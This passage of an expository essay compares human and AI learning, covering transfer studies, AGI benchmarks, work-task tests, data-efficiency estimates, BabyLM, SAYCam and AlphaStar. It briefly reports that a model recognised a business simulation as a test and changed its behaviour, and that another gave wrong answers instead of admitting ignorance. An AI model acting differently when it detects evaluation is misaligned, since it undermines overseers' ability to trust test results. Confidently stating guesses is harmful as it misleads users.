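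In another study, the same researchers asked ten- and eleven-year-olds and college students to plan the recovery of the bald eagle. Both groups' plans were very poor. But when asked what they would want to find out, the children mostly asked about individual eagles, such as how big they are, while the students asked about habitats and predators. Better questions probably lead to faster learning, though the researchers didn't measure this, and the students were also years older.

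Bransford and Schwartz are right that a single test can miss a benefit. Thorndike and Woodworth acknowledged in 1901 that training might make a second skill quicker to learn even if it didn't improve that skill, but they didn't test this. In these examples, however, the earlier learning is related to the later: one text editor to another, memory data to a lecture on memory, and biology to eagles. They are good evidence that near transfer is larger than it looks on the first day, but they don't show transfer between unrelated subjects, such as chess and law.

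### Shared abilities, separate skills

The two bodies of evidence are compatible because one concerns differences between people and the other the effects of training. Someone who learned medicine quickly will probably learn to fly faster than average, since the same memory and reasoning affect both. It doesn't follow that medical training improved her memory or reasoning. Practice at stitching wounds won't help a surgeon land an aircraft, and she will have to learn the controls and procedures much as any other adult would. But she can already read the manual, do the arithmetic, and tell when she hasn't understood something.

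Reading and arithmetic help with almost every later subject because those subjects use text and numbers. They are shared elements in Thorndike and Woodworth's sense, so they aren't real exceptions to the rule that skills don't spread. People become broadly capable by learning many skills one at a time, helped by abilities they already have and a few skills they can use nearly everywhere.

Douglas Detterman made perhaps the strongest case that people rarely transfer what they learn. Detterman (1993) acknowledges that this is hard to believe, since civilisation seems to progress by people applying old principles to new situations. Civilisation can probably progress this way even if transfer is rare, because only a few people need to notice that an old principle applies. Everyone else can learn it from them, just as Gick and Holyoak's students could use the fortress story once somebody told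 them it might help.

Training in one field doesn't usually make people better at a distant one, so this kind of transfer is a poor test of whether AI is general. How far training does spread in AI models is a separate question. A better standard is how quickly people can learn an unfamiliar job when they have instruction, feedback and everything they already know. Joscha Bach's complaint that AI systems need to read too much is about this kind of learning, so the weakness of far transfer in people doesn't answer it.

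Comparisons between people and models also need matching conditions. A trainee pilot has an instructor and months to improve, whereas a model that gets one attempt at a new kind of problem is taking a sequestered test. A model whose input contains little besides a relevant example and the problem has almost been told which story to use, so its results should be compared with the 92% success rate of people who were given a hint.

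## How broad current AI systems are

Performance breadth is the easiest kind of generality to measure, because researchers can give one model many kinds of task and see which it does well. Finding hard enough tasks has become difficult. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) reports that leading models now score above 90% on MMLU, a popular set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Researchers have therefore begun testing models on harder exams, on the abilities that psychologists test in people, and on tasks that people are paid to do.

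### Humanity's Last Exam

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced a much harder set of questions in mathematics, the sciences and the humanities. The set now has 2,500 questions. According to Scale AI, which built the exam with the Center for AI Safety, nearly 1,000 specialists from more than 500 institutions contributed, and the prize for each of the 50 best questions was $5,000. One question is about the tendons that attach to a small bone in a hummingbird's tail. Another requires translating a tombstone inscription in Palmyrene, an ancient Aramaic script.

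No single person could cover this range. Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* reports that human experts score around 90% in their own fields. If an expert's field supplied a twentieth of the questions and she could answer no others, she would score about 4.5% on the whole exam.

When Humanity's Last Exam came out in early 2025, OpenAI's o1 got about 8% and its older GPT-4o got 2.7%, according to the University of Sydney (2026). The best score had risen to 48.4% by February 2026. Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released in September 2026, got 61.4% in the independent tests reported in Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark*.

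o1 took the full exam, in which 14% of the questions depend on an image, while Opus 5.5's 61.4% is for the text questions only. This difference can't explain much of the rise, since Opus 5.5 would still get about 53% on the full exam if it got every image question wrong.

The choice of questions matters more. The organisers rejected any question that leading models of the time could answer, which guaranteed low scores at the start. Suppose a teacher sets an exam using only questions that last year's class got wrong. This year's class will do better even if it is no more able, because its pupils make different mistakes. Some of the early rise in scores probably happened for the same reason. Some of the official answers also seem to be wrong. FutureHouse, a research organisation, estimated in 2025 that published research contradicted the answers to about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology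 questions.

Despite these problems, a score of 61% is good evidence that one model can answer specialist questions in far more fields than any person can. Phan and colleagues warn that a high score would not by itself suggest AGI or an ability to do independent research, since every question is closed-ended and has an answer that is easy to check.

### Ten human abilities

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) tried to cover everything a mind does apart from controlling a body. They count an AI system as AGI if its mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. Their list of these abilities comes from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists built from a century of factor analysis, the technique that also produced g. The theory puts g at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning below it, and dozens of narrow abilities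 at the bottom.

Hendrycks and colleagues chose ten broad abilities and gave each a maximum of 10 points, so that 100 points would mean AGI:

| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Knowing what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Finding the typos in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solving a geometry problem | 4 | 10 |
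| On-the-spot reasoning | Working out a hidden rule for sorting cards | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Adding a number to a list and reversing it | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recalling an address from earlier in the day | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Listing uses for a pencil; not inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Recognising a shape after it has turned | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribing a talk | 0 | 6 |
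| Speed | Copying as much text as possible in a minute | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

The points for each ability come from narrower tests. In reasoning, for instance, induction is worth 4 points, deduction and understanding other people's beliefs are worth 2 each, and planning and adaptation are worth 1 each. GPT-5 got full marks for deduction, beliefs and planning, half marks for induction and nothing for adaptation, for a total of 7 out of 10. In the adaptation test, the participant has to work out how to sort cards when told only whether each attempt was right.

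GPT-5's total is 30 points higher than GPT-4's. Reading and writing, mathematics, and reasoning together account for 17 of these points. Images and sound, on which GPT-4 scored zero, account for another 10. Neither model scored any points for storing long-term memories. The tests of this ability include remembering a shopping list, recalling the plot of a film from last weekend, and laying out a balance sheet in the format a colleague explained earlier in the week.

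The new clerk uses this ability to learn an office's routine, while a model has to rely on notes that its harness saves. Whether notes should count is debatable. People use notebooks too, but a person who relied on one for everything that happened before this morning would have a serious impairment.

The 57% score no longer describes the best systems. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, and Hendrycks and colleagues tested it in "Auto" mode, in which the system sets its own reasoning time. In August 2026 the project's website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, so newer models have no official score. The Hendrycks definition also specifies kinds of task instead of a fixed list of questions. This makes it harder for developers to train a model on the answers, but also means that two assessors could give the same model different totals.

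### Whether a human test structure suits a machine

The total depends heavily on the weights. If memory storage counted for half the marks and the other nine abilities shared the rest equally, GPT-5 would get about 32%. If memory storage were left out of the score, it would get 63%. Equal weights are a reasonable default, but the psychology doesn't require them.

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects to averaging the scores, because an average can hide a missing ability. One alternative is the geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root, so a single zero makes the result zero. This captures the idea that a general mind can't completely lack a basic ability, but GPT-4 and GPT-5 would both score 0, which would hide all the progress between them.

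The choice of abilities also affects the result. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) points out that a standard version of the theory has 16 broad abilities, and that Hendrycks and colleagues left out the six physical or sensory ones. If all 16 counted equally and GPT-5 scored zero on the missing six, its score would fall from 57% to about 36%. Hendrycks and colleagues left out touch and movement to measure the mind separately from its sensors and limbs. That suits their definition, but it excludes most of the manual skill a surgeon learns in residency.

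A deeper problem is that the theory describes how people differ from one another. Psychologists can infer more than vocabulary from a vocabulary test because, in people, the score is related to how well they learn. An adult who knows a lot of history must have stored it in memory at some point. GPT-5 scores 9 out of 10 for general knowledge and 0 for storing new memories, a combination that is very rare in healthy adults. So a high score on one human test doesn't justify the usual conclusions about a model's other abilities. This is also a reason to test the abilities separately, as Hendrycks and colleagues do, since an ordinary exam would have missed the gap.

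Success on a test can also come from a shortcut. In The Yale Review, Mitchell describes a network that was very accurate at telling malignant skin lesions from benign ones. It turned out to be using the rulers in some of the photographs, which doctors more often placed beside malignant lesions. Researchers who study babies and animals design control experiments to catch such mistakes, and she would like AI researchers to do the same.

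*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) observes that breadth in this definition means covering several domains and doesn't require a system to cope with new conditions. Apart from memory storage and the small adaptation test, the score therefore measures performance breadth much more than learning breadth.

### Two tests of paid work

OpenAI's GDPval measures economically valuable skills, which Hendrycks and colleagues don't try to do. It covers 44 occupations from nine industries. Experienced professionals wrote the tasks, based on their own work. The public set has 220 tasks, according to Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA Leaderboard*. The work produced is mostly documents, slides and spreadsheets. Other professionals from the same occupation compare the model's work with a human expert's, without knowing which is which.

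In OpenAI's first results, from September 2025, the best model won or tied in just under half of these comparisons. According to Buntz (2025) in *How GPT-5.2 stacks up against Gemini 3.0 and Claude Opus 4.5*, OpenAI claimed that December that GPT-5.2 won or tied in 70.9% and worked 11 times as fast as the professionals. The claim calls for some caution because OpenAI was reporting on its own model and its own test.

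Artificial Analysis runs the same tasks independently but compares models with one another, using Elo ratings like those in chess. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much*, Claude Fable 5 had a rating of 1,932 in June 2026, and Claude Opus 4.8 had 1,890. A gap of 42 points means Fable 5's work should beat Opus 4.8's about 56% of the time. The ratings don't measure how either model compares with a professional.

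Scores on the Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, are far lower. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* describes 240 real projects from 23 kinds of freelance work, which together took professionals more than 6,000 hours and were worth over $140,000. The median project took about 11.5 hours and was worth $200, according to Scale AI, but the average was at least 25 hours because some projects were much larger. Human judges compare the AI system's work with what a paid professional delivered. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* defines the automation rate as the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good.

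The best system achieved 2.5%, or six projects, in October 2025. By July 2026 the best rate was 16.1%, or about 39 projects, according to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 464*. The organisers ran the newer models with a better harness, so the models account for only part of the increase. In November the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz described a further large gain for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

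At the end of 2025, OpenAI reported that its model did at least as well as professionals on 71% of GDPval tasks, while the best rate on a test of freelance projects had been 2.5%. Both tests use nearly the same standard, so most of the gap must come from the type of work. Most GDPval tasks end in a document, which suits a language model. The freelance projects include 3D models, architectural drawings, animation and audio, which require a model to operate specialised software and check whether the result looks or sounds right.

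Large projects also give a system more opportunities to fail. Suppose a model gets each part of a project right 90% of the time, and a client rejects the whole project if any part is wrong. The model would succeed on 81% of projects with two parts but only 35% of those with ten. Some direct evidence supports this. Mowshowitz reports that Fable 5.2 scores 89% with partial credit but 55% under strict marking on OSWorld 2.1, a test of operating a desktop computer. Many failures in the cockpit tests were also of this kind.

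Neither test covers a whole job, because someone has already worked out what the client wants, gathered the files and written the brief before the model starts. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect scores on these tests to rise as models become more useful. But they point out that the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, so even a very high score wouldn't mean that AI could replace people in these professions.

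The human standard in both tests is also a group of specialists, each working in their own field. If the freelance projects were spread evenly over the 23 kinds of work, an animator who could do nothing else would complete about 4% of them. By that measure, a system that completes 16% has greater performance breadth than most individual freelancers. But a client who needs an animation would still hire the animator, because she can reliably finish the job. She could probably also learn a related kind of work within months, which the 4% doesn't reflect.

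### The uneven ability profile

Fable 5.2 has the uneven abilities that Mitchell describes. Mowshowitz reports that a team of 1,000 Fable 5.2 agents took 30 hours to write out a complete proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Mathematicians had already proved the theorem, but translating the proof into Lean is an enormous technical job. Yet the model did poorly on Vending-Bench, a simulation of running a vending-machine business. Andon Labs, which runs the simulation, found that it was worse at negotiating, paid 40% more for its stock and had trouble with memory.

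Fable 5.2's poor business result may understate what it can do, because the result was partly due to caution. The model recognised the simulation and treated supplier failures and customer complaints as traps, so it placed small orders and took few financial risks. Its problems with memory and negotiation look more like real weaknesses.

Earlier models had already done very well on the bar examination, but on the Legal Agent Benchmark, which uses realistic legal assignments, Fable 5.2 gets 7.2% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra gets 8.6%. In Artificial Analysis' version, work that meets every criterion still gets no credit if it contains one serious fabrication. The low scores show that these models can't yet produce finished legal work dependably, but we would need to mark lawyers' work by the same rule to know how far behind lawyers the models are.

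A model's knowledge of facts is a poor guide to how well it recognises what it doesn't know. In June 2026, Claude Fable 5 had the best score on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, but when it didn't have the right answer, it gave a wrong one 55% of the time instead of saying that it didn't know.

Particular weaknesses can disappear quickly. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* gives scores on RoboDojo, which tests how well a model controls a simulated two-armed robot from camera images. Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, got 27.6%. Two months later Fable 5.2 got 64.9%, compared with 29.8% for GPT-6 Astra. Older examples of strange failures therefore need checking before anyone applies them to current systems. Mitchell cites a school arithmetic problem about picking kiwis, in which models from 2025 or earlier did much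 worse after researchers added the irrelevant detail that five of the kiwis were small.

People also have uneven abilities, but an employer who knows that a surgeon can operate can safely assume that she will remember yesterday's patient and say so if she loses track of the instruments. Inferring one ability from another is much less safe with a model, so each kind of work needs its own test. Jobs have also developed around what people find easy to combine, which makes a model's mix of abilities look odder than it otherwise might.

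### A general factor across models

David Ilić and Gilles Gignac (2024) analysed the scores of 591 language models on 12 tests of knowledge, reading, mathematics and reasoning. Models that did well on one test tended to do well on the rest, and a general factor accounted for much of this correlation, as g does in people. Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto (2024) found that a single dimension explained nearly 80% of the variance in benchmark scores across about 100 models, a much larger share than g usually explains in people.

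Other research suggests that AI models' abilities vary along more than one dimension. Ryan Burnell and colleagues (2023) studied 29 models on 27 tasks and concluded that three factors (reasoning, comprehension and basic language modelling) described the results better than one. Their sample was small, and the number of factors depends partly on which tests researchers include.

A strong general factor might only mean that the sample contains both large and small models. Here are invented scores for eight models on two tests:

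| | Test A | Test B |
|---|---|---|
| Small models | 28, 28, 32, 32 | 28, 32, 28, 32 |
| Large models | 68, 68, 72, 72 | 68, 72, 68, 72 |

Scores on test A don't predict scores on test B among the small models or among the large ones. Yet across all eight models the correlation is 0.99, because large models do better on both tests. Similarly, if a psychologist tested toddlers and adults together, age would produce a much stronger general factor than the one among adults alone.

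The real data fit this explanation well. Ilić and Gignac found that models with more parameters had higher general scores, though with diminishing returns. Ruan and colleagues found that within each family of models, scores on the main dimension rose steadily with the logarithm of the computing power used in training. The models in these samples are also far from independent. Many are modified copies of the same few originals, most learned from overlapping web text, and developers try to do well on all the popular benchmarks.

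The general factor may still be real despite this. More training on more varied text improves many abilities together. Model size is an alternative explanation for the correlations, but it may also cause a general ability. To tell these possibilities apart, researchers would have to compare models of equal size and training, or train one model further on a single subject and see what else improves.

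The general factor is also compatible with the uneven profile, because it describes how models compare with each other rather than how one model's performance varies across tasks. If every model has the same weakness, the correlations don't reveal it. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero on long-term memory storage, for example. If every model scored zero on a test, the results couldn't correlate with those of any other test, so it would drop out of the analysis.

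## How much data people and AI models learn from

Current models owe much of their breadth to the text they train on, which is far more than anyone could read in a lifetime. Dwarkesh Patel, in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), puts the difference at "close to a million fold". He estimates that people hear and read about 2,000 words an hour. That adds up to 200 million words in 100,000 waking hours, or about 15 hours a day for 18 years. He estimates that leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens.

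### Counting words

Patel counts a word as one token. In large models, English text usually comes to about 1.3 tokens a word, so 200 million words are about 260 million tokens. The ratio varies, and the tokeniser used in *Different Corpora, Different Skills?* (2026) turned 10 million words into 19.5 million tokens, or 1.95 tokens a word.

Studies of the speech that young children hear mostly suggest a lower figure. Betty Hart and Todd Risley recorded 42 American families and reported in 1995 that children heard an average of 2,153 words an hour if their parents were professionals, 1,251 in working-class families and 616 in families on welfare. In 2017, Jill Gilkerson and colleagues published results from more than 300 families whose children, aged up to four, wore a small recorder all day. Adults spoke about 12,300 words within the children's hearing in 12 hours. At that rate, a person would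 hear 81 million words by age 18, or 105 million tokens. A teenager who reads for an hour a day at 240 words a minute adds another 5 million words a year, so 200 million is a reasonable total for a keen reader from a talkative home.

The table shows how many tokens a model trains on for each token that a person has met by 18.

| Training text | Tokens | Person with 200 million words | Person with 81 million words |
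|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla (2022) | 1.4 trillion | 5,400 | 13,000 |
| Llama 3 (2024) | 15 trillion | 58,000 | 140,000 |
| Qwen 3 (2025) | 36 trillion | 140,000 | 340,000 |
| Hypothetical | 100 trillion | 380,000 | 950,000 |
| Hypothetical | 260 trillion | 1,000,000 | 2,500,000 |

Patel's ratio of a million is therefore right only if a model trains on 200 to 260 trillion tokens, using his own estimate of how much data people learn from, or about 100 trillion, using the lower estimate. Some leading models may have trained on that much, but their developers rarely publish the figure. For the published corpora in the table, the ratio is mostly in the tens or hundreds of thousands.

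These ratios compare total exposure. They don't measure sample efficiency, because the two learners don't reach the same level. Llama 3 learned from its 15 trillion tokens to write in several languages and answer questions about law and medicine, which few 18-year-olds can do.

### Adding the senses

Children also learn from what they see, hear and touch. In a 2024 lecture, LeCun compared a four-year-old's vision with the text used to train a language model. He assumed that the two optic nerves have 2 million fibres in all, that each carries 10 bytes a second, and that the child has been awake for 16,000 hours:

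$$2{,}000{,}000 \times 10 \times 16{,}000 \times 3{,}600 \approx 1.15 \times 10^{15}\ \text{bytes}$$

This is 1,150 terabytes. Ten trillion tokens of text, at two bytes each, take up 20 terabytes, so the child has received about 58 times as much data.

LeCun's figure of 10 bytes a second for each fibre is probably too high. Kristin Koch and colleagues measured the signals leaving guinea-pig retinas in 2006 and estimated that a human retina sends about 10 million bits a second. Spread over a million fibres, that is 10 bits each, an eighth of LeCun's 10 bytes. The two eyes also see nearly the same scene, so the second adds much less information than the first. If it adds a fifth as much, the total is 12 million bits a second. Over the roughly 200 million seconds that a child is awake before the age of 12, that is 300 terabytes.

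Text corpora have also grown since LeCun's estimate, and 40 trillion tokens is now a better figure for a large one. How the two amounts compare depends on the unit:

| Unit | Vision | Text | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bytes, LeCun's figures (to age 4) | 1,150 terabytes | 20 terabytes | Child has 58 times as much |
| Measured retinal signal against stored text (to age 12) | 300 terabytes | 80 terabytes | Child has 4 times as much |
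| Information in both (to age 12) | 300 terabytes | 20 terabytes | Child has 15 times as much |
| Tokens, at one image a second (to age 12) | 51 billion | 40 trillion | Model has 780 times as much |

Bytes measure how much space a file takes up, which depends on how it is stored. Information, measured in bits, is the part that a good predictor couldn't have guessed. English has about one bit of information per character because most letters are easy to guess from the letters before them. A token of four characters therefore has about 4 bits of information but takes up 16 bits of storage. This is why the figure for text falls from 80 terabytes in the second row to 20 in the third.

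A model's designer decides how much data each token holds. The last row assumes that a model divides each image into 256 patches, each of which is one token. Each visual token represents about 47,000 bits from the retina, while a text token represents 4 bits. At 24 images a second instead of one, the child would have 1.2 trillion visual tokens, and the model would have 33 times as many tokens as the child instead of 780 times as many. Patel estimates that all of a person's sensory data up to adulthood comes to tens to hundreds of billions of tokens, which is about what one image a second would give.

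None of these units measures how much there is to learn from the data. A 1,000-token page about volcanoes has some 4,000 bits of information. The optic nerves transmit that much in a third of a millisecond, but nobody learns as much about volcanoes in that time. Much of what a child sees is also repetitive, such as the same room for hours. The best conclusion from the 15-fold figure is that, in at least one sense, a sighted child learns from no less data than a language model. The comparison also omits the images, sound and video that many leading models now train on.

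### People who cannot see or hear

Patel objects that people who are blind or deaf have the same general intelligence as everyone else, although they miss most of the data from one sense. If visual data explained why people need so few words, blind people should need many more words or end up knowing much less.

Research on blind children supports him. Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman's 1985 book *Language and Experience* describes a girl blind from birth. When she was about three and someone told her to "look up", she raised her hands, whereas sighted children wearing blindfolds tilted their heads. She had given "look" a sensible meaning, exploring with the hands, without any visual data.

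The argument that words alone are enough is weaker. Good-quality compressed sound takes up about 128,000 bits a second, so 12 years of hearing come to about 26 trillion bits. That is roughly a sixth of the information in 40 trillion tokens of text, and touch and movement would add more, though how much is harder to estimate. A blind child therefore receives far less data than a sighted one, but still a great deal that isn't language. She can also choose which objects to handle, and she learns the results of her actions immediately.

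Deafblind people provide a stricter test. Helen Keller lost her sight and hearing at 19 months, learned language from words that her teacher spelled into her hand, and graduated from Radcliffe College in 1904. However, she had seen and heard before her illness, and she was an exceptional student with a teacher almost constantly beside her. Her case shows that a person can reach a high intellectual level with very little sight or hearing, although touch was essential to her education.

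Patel adds that deaf people who use sign language and reading take in far fewer than 200 million words. This is probably true of many, since it is hard to follow a conversation without watching it. But a deaf child with signing parents has a full language from birth, and deaf children who lack a full language are often harmed by it. Rachel Mayberry and colleagues found in 2002 that deaf adults who had little access to any language in early childhood were much worse at grammar than those who had learned a spoken or signed language early. So people can do without most of the sensory data, but early access to some language seems to matter a lot.

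### Training a model on a child's quota of words

The BabyLM Challenge, an annual research competition since 2023, limits language models to roughly the number of words a child encounters. Entrants train a model on at most 100 million words, about what a child has encountered by age 13, or on at most 10 million in a smaller category.

*Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) reports that the best entries in the first year outperformed models trained on trillions of words. The organisers' latest full results, in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025), show the limits of this success. The BLiMP test gives a model pairs of sentences such as "The keys are lost" and "The keys is lost" and checks whether it assigns the grammatical one a higher probability. On this test, some models trained on 100 million words did about as well as a Llama model with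 70 billion parameters. On GLUE, which includes tasks such as judging whether one sentence follows from another, the BabyLM models fell short of people. On EWoK, a test of basic knowledge about the world, they did little better than guessing.

Charpentier and colleagues also found that in-context learning doesn't reliably develop in models trained on so little text. They cite research in which the internal mechanism for it developed only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, ten to twenty times what a person encounters by age 18, by Patel's estimate. Children can do something similar after much less exposure to language. In 1978, Susan Carey and Elsa Bartlett had a teacher ask three- and four-year-olds for "the chromium tray, not the blue one". Many of them later remembered something about the new word, although they had probably heard fewer than 20 million words by then.

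The match with children's experience is only approximate. Entrants may train on their text ten times, for a total of a billion words. Only 29 million of the 100 million words in the organisers' 2025 corpus are speech to children, and the rest includes film subtitles, stories and Wikipedia articles in simple English. Using more child-directed speech might not improve the scores, since some entrants found that it made their models worse on standard tests (Edman and Fraser, 2026, *Qwenfant*). Wilcox and colleagues (2025) conclude from the first competition that models can learn robust facts about grammar from a human quantity of text, but not yet in the way that people plausibly do.

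Adding pictures or conversation to a model's training has not helped so far, though it should if children need few words because they can also see and talk back. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026) reports that no entry trained on both text and images beat the organisers' baseline models, and that no entry trained with feedback from a larger model beat the best text-only entries. These results are weak evidence about children, because the 2025 competition had only one entry with images, and captioned photographs are a poor substitute for handling objects.

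Progress on text alone has also slowed. In 2025, the best new entry in the 100-million-word category averaged 58.4 on the language tasks, while versions of the previous year's winner scored up to 63.0. Edman and Fraser's model led the 2026 multilingual category when they submitted it, partly because a large language model had summarised and translated its training text. The large model had learned from far more text than a child encounters, so this improvement doesn't show how much a model can learn from 100 million words alone.

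Another way to make up for scarce text is to use much more computing power. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) tested this with 200 million tokens, close to Patel's figure for a person. It trained larger models on the same text repeatedly, with stronger safeguards against memorising it, and averaged the predictions of several models. It estimates that with unlimited computing power this would work as well as giving the standard method 5.17 times as much text. This saving is useful but much smaller than the ratio of 58,000.

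### Learning from a child's own video

Some researchers have trained models on what particular children saw and heard. Their main source is SAYCam, about 500 hours of video from three children who wore head-mounted cameras between 6 and 32 months of age. According to *Self-supervised learning through the eyes of a child* (2020), the families recorded for an hour or two each week, so the cameras missed nearly everything the children experienced.

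Wai Keen Vong, Brenden Lake and colleagues published the best-known of these studies in *Science* in 2024. They used 61 hours of video from one child, about 1% of his waking time over the period. They trained a model on frames from the video, paired with transcripts of what people were saying at the time. Training made the model's representation of each frame more similar to that of the accompanying words and less similar to those of other words. The researchers then tested the model on 22 words, giving it a word, such as "ball", and four pictures to choose from. It chose the right picture 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. A model trained on 400 million captioned images from the web scored 67%.

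A model with no built-in knowledge of language can therefore learn some words from a small sample of one child's experience. But the words were common ones for visible things, and most of the test pictures came from the same child's video. Accuracy fell to 35% when the test used pictures of objects on a plain background and a longer list of words. The model also couldn't speak or follow a sentence, which many two-year-olds can do.

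Later work indicates that the result does not depend on the first child being unusual or on repeated training. With automatic transcription, Vong and Lake had seven times as much data for *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning* (2025), and models trained separately on data from each of the three children learned to match words to objects. The original model went through the same recordings many times in random order, whereas a child lives through each day once. *Continual Visual and Verbal Learning Through a Child's Egocentric Input* (2026) reports that a model can also learn such words from one pass through the video in its original order.

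The same recordings suggest that a child's visual data is very repetitive. *Learning high-level visual representations from a child's perspective without strong inductive biases* (2023) compares vision models trained on SAYCam with models trained on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million varied photographs. The SAYCam models reached 65–70% of the performance of a model trained on all of ImageNet. A model trained on a tenth of ImageNet, about 130,000 photographs, performed about as well on these tests as the SAYCam models did with 500 hours of video, or some 50 million frames.

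### AlphaStar's years of practice

People and AI systems seem easier to compare on games, because both can practise the same game and we can measure their practice in hours. A well-known example is AlphaStar, which DeepMind built in 2019 to play the strategy game StarCraft II. It is a historical case, since it learned only that game and had none of a modern model's general knowledge. Published figures for its practice range from 200 to more than 13,000 years.

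The lower figure comes from DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), which describes the version of AlphaStar that beat two professional players. In 14 days of training, each agent experienced "up to 200 years" of play. DeepMind trained many agents by having them play against one another in a league, so 200 years is the most that any one of them practised. This version played only one of the game's three races, on one map.

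The higher figure is an estimate for the version that Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, described later that year. It played all three races and ranked above 99.8% of human players. The researchers trained 12 agents for 44 days. Each agent learned from about 50,000 game steps a second but used every step twice, so only 25,000 were new. A step lasted about 0.37 seconds of game time on average, which gives

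$$12 \times 25{,}000 \times 0.37 \times 44 \times 86{,}400 \approx 4.2 \times 10^{11}\ \text{seconds}$$

or about 13,300 years for the whole league. That is 1,100 years for each agent, and counting the reused steps would double both numbers. So the published totals differ partly because the later version trained for longer, but mostly because one figure is for a single agent and the other for all of them.

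A professional who practised eight hours a day for ten years would have played for the equivalent of 3.3 years without a break. AlphaStar practised 60 times as long by the lowest count, and 4,000 times as long if we count the whole league. Counting the league is fair if we want to know what it took to produce the final player, but the 3.3 years leave out the thousands of other players' games that human professionals also learn from.

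AlphaStar also learned from other players' games. Its agents began by imitating 971,000 human games, about 18 years of play, and this alone made them better than 84% of human players. In a simplified experiment, Vinyals and colleagues found that an agent trained without any human games had an Elo rating of 149, compared with 1,540 for one that made full use of them. Most of AlphaStar's extra practice therefore went into improving from good to exceptional, the stage at which people also improve more slowly.

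### Differences that remain under every count

Llama 3 trained on far more words than a person meets, whichever estimate we choose. Someone who heard or read 2,000 words every waking hour until the age of 80 would meet about 930 million words, or 1.2 billion tokens, and Llama 3 trained on more than 12,000 times as many. The model's wider knowledge doesn't fully explain this difference. If its 15 trillion tokens were divided equally among 1,000 subjects, each would have 15 billion, nearly 60 times as many as the keen reader meets by 18 on all subjects combined.

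The claim that AI models learn from thousands of times as much data as people is true only of language and of practice at particular games. Measured in bits, a sighted child has received more data in total than a large text corpus contains.

The other lasting difference is what each learner gets from the same number of words. A model trained on 100 million words with current methods can be good at grammar, but it knows little about the world and can't reliably learn from a few examples. Sight may partly explain why children do better, but it can't be the whole explanation, because blind children also learn how the world works and pick up new words quickly. It is harder to establish how much of the remaining difference comes from evolution, brain size or a better way of learning.

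## What explains the difference in data needs

People might need less data than AI models because they start out knowing more, because evolution gave them a good way to learn, because brains are bigger than the models' neural networks, or because they learn by a method that AI developers haven't matched. These explanations overlap, since evolution supplied some of what people know at the start. But researchers have tested parts of each, and for some we can calculate how much of the gap they could explain.

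### What players know before they start

In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) measured how much prior knowledge helps people play an unfamiliar game. The player climbs ladders, avoids spikes and a pink monster, fetches a key and takes it to a door. The researchers made versions that each hid or changed one kind of clue, almost always keeping the same layout and rules. A different group of 120 people played each version without being told the goal.

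| Version | Average time (minutes) | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 |
| Objects appear as plain blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Empty space looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Pictures mislead (spikes look like ice cream) | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| No two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
| Plain blocks among many decoy blocks | 7.7 | 20.2 |
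| All the visual clues hidden together | 20 | 40 |

Knowing that keys open doors and spikes are dangerous helped players, but they relied even more on the general expectations that anything that stands out is worth exploring and that things that look alike behave alike. When all the visual clues were hidden, players moved almost at random, and many gave up before the end.

Dubey and colleagues also gave a smaller game to an RL agent that began with almost no knowledge of the world. It needed about 4 million actions with either the normal or the changed pictures, while people needed 3,000 with the normal pictures and 6,500 with the changed ones. The agent slowed down only when things that worked the same way no longer looked the same, probably because its type of network treats a pattern the same way wherever it appears.

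Hiding the clues made people about 11 times slower, but the agent needed more than 1,000 times as many actions as people did. The visual clues seem to explain only a modest part of the gap. But the players still knew that things fall, that the left arrow moves the figure left and that games have goals. Dubey and colleagues made a harder version that also reversed gravity and scrambled the keys, and they struggled to finish it themselves even after playing an earlier version hundreds of times. Since nobody can hide everything an adult knows, the experiment shows only the minimum that prior knowledge contributes.

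Prior knowledge can also mislead people. In another small game, 30 people went straight to a princess, assuming that she was the goal, and missed rewards hidden elsewhere. An agent that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

### A program with built-in concepts

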